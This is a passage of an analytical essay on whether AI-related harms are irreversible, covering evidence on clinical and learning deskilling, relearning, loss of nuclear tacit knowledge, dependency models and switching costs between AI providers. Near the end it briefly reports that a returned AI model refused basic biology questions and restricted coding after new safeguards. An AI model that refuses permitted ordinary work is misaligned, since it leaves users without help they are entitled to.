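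### Does the loose usage do any harm?

One reasonable argument for using "irreversible" loosely is that strict irreversibility is very hard to prove, because someone would have to rule out every possible future remedy. If the EU code covered only strictly irreversible harms, a company could dismiss almost any risk short of death by describing a conceivable repair. The code's broad wording avoids this argument. It also fits the code's commitment to precaution where scientific evidence is too incomplete for a full assessment.

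The word "irreversible" can also convey an urgency to ministers that a more exact phrase, such as "practically irreversible over thirty years", might not. For many of the people affected, the loose usage isn't wrong, since a worker of sixty would benefit little from a recovery that takes thirty years.

The word "irreversible" leaves out how much recovery would cost and how long it would take, and a policymaker needs both figures. Suppose a harm costs a country 1 billion a year, and a safeguard that would certainly prevent it costs 10 billion. If the country can repair the damage in three years for 2 billion, the harm costs 5 billion in total, and the safeguard isn't worth buying. If the damage lasts for thirty years, the harm costs 30 billion before any discounting, and the safeguard is worth buying. Both harms could meet the EU code's description if the repair took extraordinary effort.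 The "irreversible dependency" model at least includes a recovery time.

Calling a costly-to-reverse harm permanent can also discourage people from repairing it. Nobody pays for retraining if they think the skill is gone for good, and a regulator who believes a market can't recover won't try a temporary over-correction. The harm then persists because no one tries to end it, which makes it appear permanent.

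OpenAI's wording carries the opposite risk, because "feasible" is vague enough that a company could treat a harm as remediable when a remedy is possible only in theory. The remedy might need the cooperation of fifty governments, or of people who don't believe they have been harmed.

Using the word loosely is therefore defensible when choosing which risks to examine more closely, but much less so when deciding how much to spend or whether to go ahead. The EU code could keep its broad category and have companies state, for each risk they place in it, whether any known measure would restore the earlier state, who would have to carry it out, what it would cost, and how long it would take. The estimates would often be rough, but even "two to ten years, if the grid operators cooperate" would help the regulator plan and know whom to contact first.

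## Do people who lose a skill to AI get it back?

To estimate how long a lost skill takes to recover, researchers would have to test people's unaided work before they used AI, while they were using it, and for some time after they stopped. Nobody seems to have published a study that does all three. Most studies end with a measured decline, which shows that people did worse without AI on the day of the test but not whether they would still do worse after a month of practice.

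People can also lack a skill without having lost it. The paper *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses "deskilling" for the erosion of an existing ability and "never-skilling" for the failure to develop one because AI did the work that would have taught it. Berzin and Topol introduced the two terms together, along with "mis-skilling", which means learning something wrong from an AI system's mistakes. *AI as Teammate* points out that deskilling is easier to notice because earlier assessments had shown that the person was competent. Someone who never had the skill has no such earlier results, so researchers have to compare her with people who learned without AI.

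### Doctors who look for polyps

The best evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was almost 28 years. After the AI was introduced, it was on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies unaided. Across 1,443 unaided colonoscopies, the share in which doctors found adenomas fell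 from 28.4% in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

But this was an observational before-and-after study, so anything else that changed that winter may have contributed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which would be expected if their early results were partly luck. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the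 researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could affect detection considerably.

The doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either the mix of patients had changed, or the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for.

Even if the AI caused the whole fall, the study can't show whether the fall would last, because the centres never withdrew the AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to the tool become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, they may have lost a habit of attention but kept their ability to recognise an adenoma, and the habit could return quickly once they could no longer rely on the AI.

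*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that thirteen endoscopists performed at three Norwegian clinics before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

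| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| All 13 | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) |

The odds of finding a polyp are the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one, and an odds ratio of 1 means the odds didn't change. The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it (odds ratio 1.43, interval 1.11 to 1.84) but made no significant difference to the experienced ones (0.92, 0.76 to 1.12). Neither group changed significantly between the first and third phases. For the inexperienced doctors, the odds ratio between those phases, which allows for differences between doctors, is close to 1. Their average rate seems to have risen from 31.9% to 36.3%,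 but the three who had started with the lowest rates did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase, which pushed the average up.

This is good evidence that the doctors' skills didn't collapse, but it doesn't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the lower end of the interval, 0.76, corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland. There were also only six doctors, and three did worse after the AI than before it while three did better. The researchers counted polyps by size, which the doctors judged by eye, while the Polish study counted adenomas confirmed in the laboratory.

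Another problem is that the phases came in a fixed order, so the doctors had more experience in the later ones. The inexperienced group did their third-phase examinations about 17 months after their first-phase ones, on average. Ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss caused by the AI, and the study had no comparison group that never used the AI.

The Norwegian result also doesn't show that the doctors lost a skill and then recovered it. They had the AI on in every examination of the second phase, so nobody knows how well they would have done without it then. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may disappear once the AI is gone. That would fit both results, but it's also possible that the Norwegian doctors never lost any skill, or that the Polish decline had another cause. The two results don't contradict each other, since the Polish study tested doctors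 during a period of AI use and the Norwegian study tested them afterwards, although *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the studies of deskilling inconsistent.

A third colonoscopy study weakens the case that doctors generally lose skill while AI is in use. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at one centre that had put AI in half of its examination rooms. They found that detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues note that this study shares a weakness with their own trial, because doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

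### Fifteen minutes of help

Randomised trials are better at showing that AI caused a decline, but they have followed people for much less time. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people. Some worked on fractions or reading questions with a chatbot that could give them the answers, until the researchers removed it without warning. Everyone then did three more problems alone.

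In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems, against 74% for those who had worked alone throughout. That gap is probably too large, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants with the chatbot could meet that requirement by copying its answers. The second experiment based exclusions on a test given before anyone used the AI, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In the reading experiment, it was 76% against 89%. People who had used the AI also skipped more problems, although in the second experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

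Liu and colleagues warn that if their findings hold over longer periods, the effects of daily use could be "profound and difficult to reverse", and declines that build up over years would be hard to reverse by the time anyone noticed them. But each of their sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the final test came immediately after the AI was taken away. They acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect would last a few hours. The experiments are strong evidence that relying on AI can make people do worse on the next few problems, but they didn't test how hard it would be to undo the effects of years of use.

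Part of the gap may come from a difference in practice rather than a loss of skill, because the people without AI in the fraction experiments had just solved 11 or 12 problems themselves before the test. Some of the rest may have been a loss of willingness to try. Correct answers earned no extra pay, and people who had got used to instant solutions may not have felt like working through three fraction problems. That reluctance might have passed by the next morning.

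In the second experiment, the people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. People chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Another randomised experiment found no such harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026), people answered questions without AI immediately after a task in which some of them had used it. Among those with less education, people who had used AI scored slightly higher, by 0.17 standard deviations, and neither education group did worse after using it. However, the questions were about the task they had just finished, so a good answer from the AI could still help them. Liu and colleagues set new problems, which is a harder test of whether people can manage alone.

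*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Rani et al., 2026) followed people for several weeks as they judged whether claims were true. It reports that their accuracy on new claims straight after using AI fell from week to week, while their accuracy before each session with AI showed no detectable improvement. This could mean that AI's effect builds up over time, but the study had no group that worked without AI for the same number of weeks, so boredom could also explain the decline.

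### Skills that never form

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and the others coding by hand. There were 52 developers, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. Developers who handed the whole task to the AI were somewhat more productive but learned less of the library. Shen and Tamkin also identified three ways of using the AI that kept people thinking about the problem and preserved what they learned.

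These developers didn't lose a skill, because they hadn't known the library before. The harm is that they learned less than they would have by working alone, and they could still learn the rest the following week.

In a trial with about a thousand high-school students, described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), some students practised mathematics with a basic version of GPT-4. They did 48% better on the practice problems than students who had no AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version designed to guide students largely avoided this harm.

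*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) shows that people who score lower than others after using AI have not necessarily got worse. In the study, 124 people did logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could accept a small penalty in return for a hint from an AI. All three groups placed more objects correctly per minute in the last phase than in the first. The increase was 1.95 for people with no AI, 1.66 for those with a larger penalty for hints, and 1.32 for those with a smaller one. The evidence that the smaller-penalty group improved least is weak, because the difference passes only a lenient statistical test. How often people asked for hints mattered less than how much of the time they spent working on their own first.

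A researcher who had tested these people only at the end would have found that the AI users scored lower, and might have concluded that AI had eroded their skill. The remedies also differ. Someone who once had the skill can build on what remains, but someone who never learned it needs the original training, and perhaps a teacher. That training may be harder to get ten years after leaving college.

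### Why relearning is faster than learning

People usually relearn something faster than they learned it the first time. Psychologists call the time they save "savings", and Hermann Ebbinghaus used it in the 1880s to measure his own memory. It is the share of the original learning time that someone no longer needs:

savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

If a woman took 20 hours to learn to touch-type, stopped for years, and then needed 5 hours to get back to her old speed, her savings were 75%. She might have typed terribly on the first morning, and a test then would have measured her decline accurately but given little indication of how long she would take to recover.

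*Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* (Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues, 2026) measured both decline and recovery, though it did not involve AI. Twenty-five medical students had taken an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification. A year later, with almost no practice in between, they repeated the final test, sewing up a slit in a thin silicone tube with 12 stitches. Their median time had risen from 28.5 minutes to 34.1, their errors had risen from 42 to 56, and their quality score had fallen from 9 to 7 on a scale from 4 to 12. They had kept about three-quarters of the speed they had gained on the course.

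After a break of about five minutes, the students did the test again, and their speed was back to where it had been after the course. They regained the lost speed with about half an hour of stitching, while gaining that much at the course's average pace would have taken about two hours. Their quality recovered only partly, by about one of the two points they had lost, which timing alone would not have shown. They also still made a median of five more errors than after the course, though chance could explain that difference.

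The students may have been slower a year later partly because they had not warmed up, as they had with six stitches before the earlier tests. Schildt and colleagues therefore suggest that the second attempt may better measure the effect of a year without practice.

The results may not carry over to a doctor who uses AI for twenty years. Her break from unaided work would be much longer, and the skill is harder than sewing up a tube. But she would have learned it far more thoroughly than anyone can in eight hours, and she would still be handling the instrument and looking at patients every day. It isn't obvious whether she would recover faster or more slowly than the students.

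The speed of relearning matters a great deal in the models from earlier sections. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, a population that has come to rely on AI goes back to unaided work only if the first people to try it regain enough skill before they give up. This depends on how quickly they relearn, not on how quickly they lost the skill. With one set of parameter values, people go back if AI-assisted work is worth less than 32% of an expert's work. If they relearn twice as fast, that threshold rises to 49%.

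But that model has no savings. In it, a former expert whose skill has faded to nothing relearns no faster than a complete beginner. If real experts relearn faster than beginners, as the students' recovery suggests, the model overstates how hard it is to go back. The model in *The enrichment paradox* does include something like savings, a leftover capacity to relearn. Recovery takes 28 units of model time with the leftover capacity it assumes for an individual, and about 78 with the much smaller capacity it assumes for an institution.

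### What it would take to find out

People who had fully learned a skill before AI took it over are more likely to recover it through practice than to lose it permanently. This judgement rests mostly on what psychologists know about relearning, because there is little direct evidence. Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that studies of harm from relying on AI don't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

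Patients can be harmed while a doctor regains a skill, even if she recovers it completely. Suppose a doctor performs 500 colonoscopies a year and her adenoma detection rate without AI has fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%. At the lower rate, she finds adenomas in 30 fewer patients a year. If her hospital withdraws the AI and her rate climbs back steadily over twelve months, she still finds adenomas in about 15 fewer patients that year than she would have at her original rate. One of the patients whose adenomas she missed could later die of cancer, which would be irreversible even though the doctor regained her skill. The hospital could avoid some of these misses by having her search each section of bowel alone first and then check it again with the AI on, so that she practices the skill while her patients still benefit from the AI.

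A study of recovery could combine the Polish and Norwegian designs. Doctors would do some examinations unaided throughout the period of AI use. Researchers would then withdraw the AI and test the doctors again after a week, a month and six months, alongside colleagues who had never had it. The study would have to be large because, by the standard calculation, researchers need about 820 examinations in each phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. They would need about 3,400 to tell a full recovery from one that stopped halfway, three times as many as the experienced Norwegian doctors performed in any phase. A cheaper way to start would be to have all the doctors search for polyps in the same recorded examinations, in which experts have already identified every polyp.

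## Can a profession or a society lose a skill for good?

The medical students who relearned stitching in half an hour still remembered much of what their course had taught them. In a profession, only the individual members retain a skill in this way. When a surgeon retires, the trainee who replaces her has to learn from the beginning and needs a teacher. A hospital can therefore lose a skill even if no surgeon ever forgets it.

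Suppose a profession's members are spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65, and employers stop hiring beginners because AI does the routine work that beginners used to learn from. After ten years a quarter of the members have retired, and after forty they all have. The time needed to rebuild the profession depends on how many experts are left to teach. If each expert can train one successor every five years, and the successors teach at the same pace, the profession doubles every five years. If nobody retired in the meantime, it would grow from 1,000 experts to 10,000 in about 17 years, but from ten experts it would need about 50. If no experts are left, people have to work the skill out again themselves.

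People can learn part of a skill from books, but books are least useful for tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down, such as a baker's feel for when dough is ready. Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition, which appears in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, adds that this knowledge may be impossible to write down, and that people therefore can't pass it on well through documents alone.

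### Could the world forget how to build a nuclear bomb?

If tacit knowledge matters, people could lose even a technology they have described at length. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that nuclear weapons would be "uninvented", in an important though qualified sense, if their designers stopped work and trained no successors. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories and studied how the bomb spread from country to country.

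Their study, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, begins with how badly the first designers underestimated the job. The original plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff, largely because of unforeseen engineering problems. For example, the physicists had expected to buy a gun from the military that could fire one piece of uranium into another, but they ended up designing most of it themselves.

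Countries that built nuclear bombs later already knew it was possible, yet all of them seem to have taken longer than the United States. China took about nine years. Pakistan reportedly received a detailed, successfully tested Chinese design, but still took several years to master crushing the bomb's core with explosives.

This is good evidence that documents are not enough, but it doesn't show how much delay the missing know-how caused. Nearly every country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which took far more people and money than the design did. For this reason, MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to estimate how many months or years the design alone would take.

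They don't think the loss would be permanent either. After a gap of perhaps two generations the tacit knowledge might vanish, but people could still re-create nuclear weapons, in a process closer to inventing than copying. They would know that it was possible, and they could borrow skills from nuclear power and conventional explosives. A crude bomb might also need less expertise than the ones governments have built. China's programme seems to have had nobody who had worked directly on a bomb design before, so a country can acquire this skill without experienced designers, though China's effort involved several hundred thousand people.

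Supporters of nuclear disarmament would like the skill of building the weapons to be lost for good, but they don't rely on forgetting alone. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of a larger task that includes dismantling the institutions and networks of materials behind the weapons.

### The price of relearning Fogbank

Fogbank is a secret material in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. A plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American warheads, decided to make it again. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained of the old production line.

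Staff reconstructed the process from the available records, but the material they first produced was too pure. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal explaining that the warhead needed an impurity present in the original Fogbank. The original makers may never have known that the impurity mattered, in which case even perfect notes of what they knew would have left it out. The agency recertified the process in 2008, eight years after deciding to restart production.

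GAO put the cost of the Fogbank problems at $69 million: $22 million for fixing production, $23 million for developing a substitute material, and $24 million for keeping an assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills. The total is about 2% of the programme's estimated $3.1 billion cost, but it excludes the new plant, so the full cost of regaining the skill was higher. The first refurbished warhead arrived a year late, in September 2008.

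Forgetting caused only part of the delay. The new plant opened about a year late because of an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules. The agency also moved money away from the pilot plant, where staff could have practised. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation therefore reads GAO's report as evidence of mismanagement rather than missing expertise. Mismanagement explains much of the lost year, but better managers would still have had to discover the impurity. The two causes are also connected. In 2000 the agency dropped the idea of a substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again.

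Losing the ability to make Fogbank was costly to reverse, but not irreversible. The conditions for recovery were also favourable, because the US government had plenty of money and badly wanted to make the material again.

### The equation behind "irreversible dependency"

Park, Kim and Han claim that a much wider loss would be close to permanent. Their model in *The enrichment paradox* describes human capability, *H*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

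d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

*D* is the share of tasks people delegate to AI. The first term represents learning, which happens only on the tasks people still do, is faster for those who already know something, and slows near mastery. The second term represents forgetting. *α* and *β* set the speeds of learning and forgetting. *ε*, which the paper sets at 0.01, is people's leftover capacity to relearn. If *ε* were zero, a society that had reached *H* = 0 would stay there for ever.

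The paper gives the timescale for recovery as 1/(*αε*), or 100/*α*. With *α* at 0.05, it concludes that a society starting from zero would need about 2,000 units of time to regain half its capability. But 1/(*αε*) is how long full recovery would take if people kept learning at their starting pace, and in the equation they learn faster as they go. Setting *D* to zero and solving the equation gives the time from zero to any level *H*:

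*t* = ln[(*H* + *ε*) / (*ε*(1 − *H*))] / (*α*(1 + *ε*))

For *H* = 0.5 and *ε* = 0.01, this comes to about 4.6/*α*. When *α* is 0.05, that is 92 units, less than a twentieth of the paper's figure. If recovery starts from 1% of full capability, the formula also reproduces the paper's simulated recovery times of about 78 units for an institution (*ε* = 0.01) and 28 for an individual (*ε* = 0.25).

The paper's error grows as *ε* shrinks. Reducing *ε* to 0.001 would raise the paper's timescale from 2,000 units to 20,000, but the time given by the solution would rise only from 92 to 138. A society's remaining ability to relearn can therefore be very small without making recovery hopeless.

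The paper doesn't fix the length of a unit in its simulations, so 92 units is hard to convert to years. This affects its claim that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover. If a unit is a month, then at the simulations' forgetting rate of 0.03, ten years of complete delegation would leave about 3% of the original capability, but society would regain half of full capability within eight years. If a unit is a year, regaining half from zero would take 92 years, but a decade of complete delegation would remove only about a quarter of the capability.

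The paper also fits the equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries, which gives an *α* of 0.013 and a *β* of 0.004, apparently per year. At these rates, capability would take about 350 years to rise from zero to half. But ten years of complete delegation would reduce it by only 4%, and a country that began at the average score for 2003 would recover the loss in about eight years. So none of these sets of values produces both a collapse within ten years and a recovery that takes centuries.

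The equation also has no threshold below which capability can't recover once the AI is gone. With *D* at zero, capability rises from any level below 1. The trap comes from a second equation, in which people delegate more when AI is better than they are. That is a reason to expect people to keep using AI, but not a reason to think they couldn't learn without it. The paper also proposes that human capability collapses once AI reaches about 85% of an expert's level, and calls this threshold "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact".

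### When removing the AI is not enough

In another model, removing the AI can fail however long people wait. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, distinguishes this hysteresis from slow adjustment. The model describes people's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, *z*, again on a scale from 0 to 1:

d*z*/d*t* = *ηsz*<sup>*γ*</sup>(1 − *z*) − *ρ*(1 − *s*)*z*

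Here *s* is how much people explore for themselves by diagnosing problems, testing ideas and correcting mistakes. An AI that only supplies answers lowers *s*, while one that makes people compare hypotheses can raise it. *η* sets the speed of rebuilding, and *ρ* sets the speed of loss.

The result depends on *γ*, which measures how strongly rebuilding relies on the ability that people already have. If *γ* is above 1, rebuilding shrinks faster than loss as *z* approaches zero, and below some level of *z*, loss exceeds rebuilding. With Battu's illustrative values (*η* = 4, *ρ* = 1, *γ* = 2 and, without AI, *s* = 0.85), that threshold is 0.046. At *z* = 0.05, rebuilding adds 0.0081 per unit of time and loss removes 0.0075, so the ability grows. At *z* = 0.04, rebuilding adds 0.0052 and loss removes 0.0060, so the ability declines toward zero. Removing the AI therefore fails to restore the ability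 only if people have already lost about 95% of the maximum.

When AI use is at its highest, the ability takes about five units of time to fall to that level. If it halves every ten years when nobody explores, five units is more than seventy years, so a profession would probably have time to notice the decline.

These values are not estimates for any real profession, though, and the threshold is sensitive to them:

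| *γ* | Threshold if *s* returns to 0.85 | Threshold if *s* returns only to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 21% |
| 3 | 24% | ability collapses from any level |

Withdrawing an AI tool may not be enough to restore a lost skill. As the right-hand column shows, much smaller losses become self-sustaining if the work has become routine in the meantime and people explore less.

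Battu justifies a *γ* above 1 by saying that rebuilding a weak skill often takes mentors, established routines and institutional memory, as well as some existing competence. That is plausible, but a shortage of teachers doesn't produce a threshold by itself. If each expert trains one successor every five years, growth is proportional to the number of experts, so *γ* is 1. For *γ* to be higher, each teacher has to achieve more when there are other teachers. Operating teams might work this way, since a surgeon can't teach anyone to operate unless an anaesthetist is there too.

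The model also leaves out help from elsewhere. With Battu's values, adding a steady inflow of 0.0017 per unit of time removes the threshold. For a profession with a full strength equivalent to 10,000 experts, that is 17 experts' worth per unit of time. A country that had lost its own specialists might get this from foreign teachers, unless other countries had lost theirs at the same time.

Battu proposes testing for a threshold by removing AI after different lengths of use and giving some randomly chosen groups extra training. If only the trained groups recovered, that would be evidence of a threshold.

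### What could make the loss permanent?

A lack of demand may be a bigger obstacle to restoring a lost skill than a lack of teachers. Governments relearned how to make Fogbank because they wanted the warheads that use it. But while an AI tool works well, students have little reason to spend years learning to manage without it. A hospital that trains them anyway pays the full cost, while other hospitals may benefit by hiring them. Battu shows that users adopt too much of the AI that replaces exploration if they care less than society does about keeping people adaptable. The loss could then be practically irreversible because nobody would pay to restore the skill.

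Losing the skill may do little harm as long as the AI keeps working. The loss matters when the AI fails or someone has to check its work, because there may be too little time to relearn the skill. During a one-day outage, a skill that would take five years to rebuild is no more useful than one that is gone for good.

Reviving a skill is also harder when nobody can tell whether they have succeeded. A test can show whether a bomb works, but doctors trying to recover an older standard of judgement might have no record of how good it was. Weapons designers had a related problem after a three-year pause in American nuclear testing that began in 1958. One of them told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people had started to believe their calculations. A later test showed that the designers had badly underestimated the effects of ageing, which threw doubt on many of the weapons. A profession that judged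 itself only by its AI-assisted results could similarly overestimate what it can do without AI.

### Practice, reserve staff and records

The most direct safeguard is protected practice, meaning work that people must do without AI. In simulations with highly capable AI, *The enrichment paradox* finds that human capability settles at 0.16 of its maximum with no such rule, 0.31 if people do 20% of tasks unaided, and 0.53 if they do 40%. The paper correctly says the 20% rule preserves 92% more capability than no rule, but that is still less than a third of the maximum. It also estimates that people are about 20% less productive on days without AI, so one such day in a five-day week would reduce output by 4%, and two would reduce it by 8%. These figures are too speculative to set a rule by, but some regulators already encourage protected practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example,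 advises airlines to have pilots fly manually more often when their workload is low.

Not everyone has to practise equally if a profession keeps a reserve of people who regularly work unaided and also teach. In Battu's model, with the original values, this reserve should be well above the threshold because recovery is faster from there. A profession starting from 5% of the maximum needs about 18 units of time to get back to half, but one starting from 10% needs only 4.4. If the profession has already dropped to 2%, having everyone explore fully (*s* = 1) for about seven units brings it back above the threshold, and it can then recover under normal conditions.

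Records cost less than reserve staff but can't fully replace them. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of notebooks, reports and welding procedures from Rocky Flats, a closed Colorado plant that made the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons. A similar archive might have saved time on Fogbank, though it could also have lacked any record of the impurity.

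The best time to find such gaps is before the experts leave. A hospital could record its radiologists explaining how they read difficult scans, including ones they have misread, and ask trainees to learn from the recordings alone. Where the trainees failed, the radiologists could still show them what the recordings left out.

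## Is dependence on an AI provider irreversible?

A hospital whose radiologists can no longer read scans unaided depends on having some AI tool, but not necessarily on its current supplier. Changing suppliers takes money and perhaps months of work. Giving up AI altogether requires people who can do the job without it, and if a profession has stopped training them, replacing them could take decades. Warnings about "dependence on AI" often fail to distinguish dependence on a particular supplier from dependence on AI in general, although the events of 2026 tested only the first.

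### What a customer pays to switch

Imagine an insurer that pays a provider 400,000 a year for an AI model that drafts replies to claims. A rival offers the same service for less. Before the insurer can accept, its engineers have to move its files, rewrite the prompts (the standing instructions that tell the model how to do the job) and rebuild the integrations, which connect the model to the insurer's own software. They then have to test everything again, because a model that makes fewer mistakes overall may still make new ones on flood claims. The one-off bill might look like this:

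| Part of the switching cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Moving data | 10,000 |
| Rewriting prompts and integrations | 60,000 |
| Retesting | 50,000 |
| Retraining staff | 30,000 |
| Replacing the old system's stored memory | 20,000 |
| Penalty for ending the contract early | 30,000 |
| Total | 200,000 |

If switching costs *C* in total and the insurer expects to stay with the rival for *n* years, switching saves money only if the rival is cheaper by more than *C*/*n* a year. With a two-year contract, the saving has to exceed 100,000 a year, or 25% of the present bill. With a four-year contract, it has to exceed 12.5%. A customer who plans to switch again after a year, because they expect a better model by then, needs a saving of more than 50%.

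Waiting for the old contract to run out avoids the penalty but delays the saving. If switching to the rival would save the insurer 10,000 a month, waiting makes sense only when the contract has less than three months left.

The present provider can make the same calculation. If the rival also charges 400,000, the provider can raise its price by almost 100,000 a year for two years before the insurer would gain by leaving. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of the economics of switching costs, describes this pattern as bargains followed by rip-offs, in which companies compete hard for new customers and then overcharge the ones they have. But as long as a good rival exists, the switching cost also limits the total overcharge to not much more than 200,000, because beyond that the insurer would leave.

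Stored memory is the least familiar obstacle to switching providers. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that a provider gains power over a customer when its system keeps a full record of their dealings that the customer can't reconstruct. In one of their examples, an AI financial adviser reminds a user that she regretted her impulsive purchases last January. A rival's adviser wouldn't have that history unless she could transfer her records. Dorri and Zwick present a theory without measurements, so it isn't clear how many people stay with a provider for this reason.

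Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that, according to the company's prospectus for selling shares, much of its revenue comes without long-term commitments and customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, roughly four months' worth at the rate of the first half of the year. It has been offering lower rates to businesses that sign multi-year deals with minimum payments they can't cancel. Such a deal makes switching more expensive, which may be a fair trade for the lower price if the business has worked out what leaving would cost.

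Investment analysts think the technical ties are stronger than the contracts. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so deeply into the systems they use to check and release software that they won't replace it even if a competitor offers a better model. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says Anthropic needs customers who would find it almost impossible to switch, but he lists this among the things it has yet to achieve. Some buyers seem able to leave. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The difficulty of switching probably varies by product, since a tool that helps release a bank's software every night is harder to replace than one that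 summarises meetings.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, a US government order accidentally tested how customers cope when a model disappears. Anthropic released Fable 5 worldwide on 9 June. Three days later, the government ordered it to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to ensure compliance, but all its other models kept working, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

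Officials feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. They allowed Mythos 5 back for more than 100 American companies and agencies in late June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes this as the market returning to its previous state.

The customers who waited didn't get quite the same product back, though. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic had added safeguards that blocked some cybersecurity questions and passed them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Some users complained that the returned model also refused basic biology questions and restricted more of their coding. Whether customers had recovered "an adequate equivalent" depended on what they used the model for.

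Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what the interruption cost customers. It probably cost most of them little, because three days is too short to build much around a new model and they could go back to the one they had used the week before. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if businesses lost a model they had relied on for three years.

The research firm Gartner advised affected companies to choose a replacement for each task, instead of accepting Anthropic's automatic switch to its weaker models, and to pause any work that couldn't tolerate lower quality. The advice was sensible but hard to follow at short notice. Only twelve weekdays passed between the order and the models' return, so a company that needed fifteen to test a replacement properly would still have been testing when Fable 5 came back. Nobody knew on 12 June that the ban would be so short.

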